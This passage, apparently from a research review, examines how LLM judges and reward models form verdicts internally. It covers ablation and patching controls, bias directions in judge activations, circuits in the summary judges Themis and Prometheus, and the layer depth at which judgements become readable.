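The control is too destructive to show this. In the two smallest models, zeroing random parts reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so zeroing the evaluator could do "less damage" and still lower accuracy on clinical questions by 30 points. The researchers also didn't match the random parts to the evaluator's layers, which may explain why the control varied so much in Qwen2.5-14B, where the standard deviation across three trials was 31 points even though the control removed only two MLPs.

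The evidence that judging collapses without the evaluator comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced connections one by one with their values from the opposite text in the pair. This pushes the rating towards the wrong answer. Zeroing the same components and measuring both judgement and knowledge would allow a direct comparison of the two effects. The evaluator they zeroed was also merged from the grammar, consistency and similarity tasks, so the test provides little evidence about preferences.

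Gemma-3-12B's evaluator clearly supports other abilities too. Zeroing its three attention heads lowered scores on three knowledge tests by 14 to 18 points, while zeroing three random heads had almost no effect. The heads probably don't store facts, since the model completed sentences such as "The capital of X is" just as well without them. They may help it choose between listed answers. Zeroing the whole evaluator did impair sentence completion, both in this model and in Gemma-3-27B, where accuracy fell from 59% to 46%.

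Feldhus and colleagues attribute Gemma-3-12B's failure on RewardBench to this entanglement. But entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's circuits recovered at least 95% of the difference on the three tasks that the entangled evaluator came from. Exact patching on RewardBench would show whether the gradient estimates had missed important connections.

### Moving a judgement from one format to another

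The researchers tested this more directly by transferring a judgement from one run to another. They recorded the shared evaluator's activations while the model gave a good text a high rating, then inserted them into a run in which the model was about to answer "No" to a yes-or-no question about a bad text. If the evaluator represents the judgement in a form that both the rating and yes-or-no formats use, the answer should change to "Yes".

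In Qwen2.5-7B, it did so in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on Yelp. The other models were much less consistent. The table lists the RewardBench results.

| Model | Difference recovered by 200 connections | Overlap between halves of the data | Answers that became "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly all | 43.5% | 100% of 84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nearly all | 43.3% | 41.2% of 51 |
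| Llama-3.1-8B | Nearly all | Not measured | 22.2% of 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Near zero | 25.6% | 7.7% (at most 26 pairs) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Nearly all | 28.7% | 5.3% (at most 26 pairs) |

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters, which they think fail to use the transferred pattern in larger models. This explanation means the experiment can hardly count against their hypothesis, because they can take any success as evidence for the shared evaluator and still blame any failure on a fragile formatter. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might themselves depend on the format, but reject this alternative mainly because of a steering experiment.

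In that experiment, they averaged the difference between activations on good and bad texts in one task and added it to the activations in another. A direction from the grammar task raised the average consistency rating in Qwen2.5-7B from 2.75 to 4.94, and random directions of the same size lowered ratings in Gemma-3-12B. But both tasks used the digits 1 to 5, so the direction might just make the model more likely to print a 5. A direction from yes-or-no prompts is a better test of whether the judgement is independent of format, and it didn't reliably raise similarity ratings. The average fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 3.04 to 3.47 in Llama-3.1-8B, and didn't change in Gemma-3-27B.

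The case for a common evaluator is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B but doubtful elsewhere. A useful control would be to transfer activations from a low-rated text, which should leave the answer at "No". If the answer changed, the transfer would be disturbing the model instead of carrying over a judgement.

### The geometry of scoring biases

Judges also change their scores in response to cues unrelated to quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, asked whether such a bias corresponds to a direction in the judge's activations. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added seven kinds of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Four kinds only added a label or note to the unchanged answer, which makes them good minimal pairs.

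Llama-3.1-8B scored the original answers at 5.84 out of 10 on average. A note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points. Even a note that most had found the answer helpful lowered the score, by about 0.46. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised the score by about 0.78. All seven judges in the study, including GPT-4.1, reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones.

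Xu and colleagues took pairs of answers with a large change in score and subtracted the last token's vector for the original answer from its vector for the version with the cue. They did this for the three open models whose activations they examined. The differences for one kind of cue lay mostly within three to five directions at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the cues became easier to tell apart in later layers. Six methods of estimating the main direction gave related results. The directions from methods that summarised the differences had cosines of at least 0.91 with each other, as did those from methods that drew a boundary between the two groups of vectors. Between these two families of methods, the cosines were only 0.55 to 0.65.

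Adding the direction to an unbiased run lowered the score, and subtracting it from a biased run brought the score back close to normal. The matching direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of a direction from another kind of cue, which had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction of the same size.

That intermediate result suggests that part of each direction just means "give a lower score". This is likely because the pairs selected to fit each unfavourable direction all had a large drop in score. For the note about reviewers, the researchers also intervened at layer 31 of Llama's 32 layers, so that test has much the same weakness as Nadaf's test of concept directions at the final layer.

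Xu and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to change scores, not that the judge normally uses them to turn a cue into a score. A linear classifier that used the directions could also predict whether a judge would mark an answer down. Its AUC on three unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

### Two judges of summaries

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced a judgement from a single error in the text to the final score digit. The judges they studied, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B), are language models fine-tuned to evaluate text, so their training is more specialised than that of an ordinary instruct model prompted to judge.

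GPT-4o inserted one error into each news summary, such as a wrong preposition, a swapped name or a changed number, and recorded which words it had changed. This produced 200 pairs of correct and faulty summaries for each of eight error types. Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, then copied activations from the run on the correct summary into the run on the faulty one. They measured the recovery of the expected rating when they copied activations around the error, and the logit difference between the two ratings when they copied them at the last token.

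Early MLPs registered the error at the changed word. In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 then carried information about the error to the last token, where later MLPs turned it into a rating. Prometheus had a similar sequence, but its last MLP worked against the correction, while Themis's last MLP had the largest positive effect.

The researchers also zeroed each of the 1,024 heads in turn. In Themis, 30% of the heads with a noticeable effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times as many as an even spread would give. Some pushed towards the rating for the faulty summary and others against it. Vasava and Jiang say these two layers implement the verdict, which is too strong, since the other 70% of heads with a noticeable effect were elsewhere.

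To find when the decision forms, they applied the vocabulary output to the last token's vector after each layer. In Themis, the five rating digits had almost no probability until about layer 22, and their total probability rose most steeply at layer 26. In Prometheus, the steepest rise was at layer 25. Both results were the same on a second set of news summaries. But because they are based on total probability, they may only show where the network becomes likely to output any digit. Computing the expected rating among the digits at each layer would show where the network chooses a particular one.

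Most of the components behind Themis's ratings seem to predate its training as a judge. The original Llama-3-8B, which the study used as a control without that training, had the same band of attention around layer 13 and a similar contribution from the later MLPs (0.131, compared with 0.125 in Themis). Fine-tuning reduced the contribution of the earlier MLPs at the last token from 0.056 to 0.010 and moved the rise in digit probability from layer 28 to layer 26. The original model changed its rating in only about 39% of pairs, fewer than Themis, so the two sets of results may come from somewhat different errors.

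### Where the decision forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) made a broader comparison in *Opening LLM Judges*, intervening on 41 judges, usually with two answers in the same prompt. They recorded the earliest layer at which replacing the residual stream reliably reversed the verdict, and the earliest at which they could read the final verdict through the vocabulary output. The table gives these depths as fractions of the network.

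| Study | Measurement | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Feldhus and colleagues | Connections shared across judging tasks | Middle to late layers |
| Xu and colleagues | Layers usually chosen for steering biases | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Vasava and Jiang | Densest band of influential heads, Themis | About 0.3 |
| Vasava and Jiang | Attention that brings the error to the last token, Themis | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Vasava and Jiang | Digits become readable | About 0.8 |
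| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Patching reverses a choice between two answers | 0.58 |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | That choice becomes readable | 0.91 |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Decision when rating one answer | 0.9 to 1.0 |

The studies agree on a rough sequence in which the network gathers evidence about the text in its first half and the verdict becomes readable near the end. Much of the disagreement about depth comes from using different measurements, which give values from 0.3 to 0.8 even within Themis. In 34 of 39 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram could change the verdict at an earlier layer than they could read it.

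For ratings of a single answer, they place the decision in the last tenth of the network, which conflicts with Vasava and Jiang's finding that information about an error reaches the last token before the halfway point. The information may be present for many layers before the judge converts it into a number. The two groups also used different models, texts and interventions, and nobody has run both tests on the same judge.

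A similar sequence would suit many tasks in which a model reads a text and answers in one word, so the agreement is weaker evidence for a judging circuit than it looks. The results also cover only judges that give a verdict immediately, whereas many judges in practice write out their reasoning first.

### How much carries over to reward models

A reward model and a judge can start from the same language model and read the same answer, so they may well share the components that detect errors or refusals. They differ in where their standards come from and how they output their judgements. According to *RM-R1* (2025), judges that write their verdict typically do so without further training, so at least part of their standard comes from the prompt rather than from preference pairs. If a judge has components specific to its output format, a reward model doesn't need them, because it doesn't write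 a verdict in a format such as "4" or "Yes".

The shared evaluator is therefore the part most likely to have a counterpart in a reward model. Vasava and Jiang's base-model control makes this more plausible, since much of what their judge used was already in the base model. But reward training could reuse those components for different preferences, or make the model depend on other components.

In Nadaf's results, Skywork's preference appeared along the reward direction at a depth of about 0.90, close to the 0.91 at which judges' verdicts became readable. The information that settled the judges' verdicts was usually present much earlier, which adds to the doubt about what Skywork's late figure means. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of only 0.31 between attribution and causal effects in judges. This supports Nadaf's warning against substituting one for the other, although their correlation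 was positive and he found a negative relationship in a few pairs.

No study appears to have compared the circuits of a judge and a reward model built on the same base model. Mukherjee and Sitaram come closest, with nine reward models among their 64 evaluators and interventions on five of them, but their main results don't include a matched pair. Suitable models already exist, since Skywork's reward model is built on Llama-3.1-8B, and Feldhus et al. and Xu et al. each studied a judge from that family.

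A researcher could run the two tests described earlier on such a pair of models, using the expected rating as the substitute score. One test is the split-half comparison of component rankings, and the other removes the judge's top components from the reward model.
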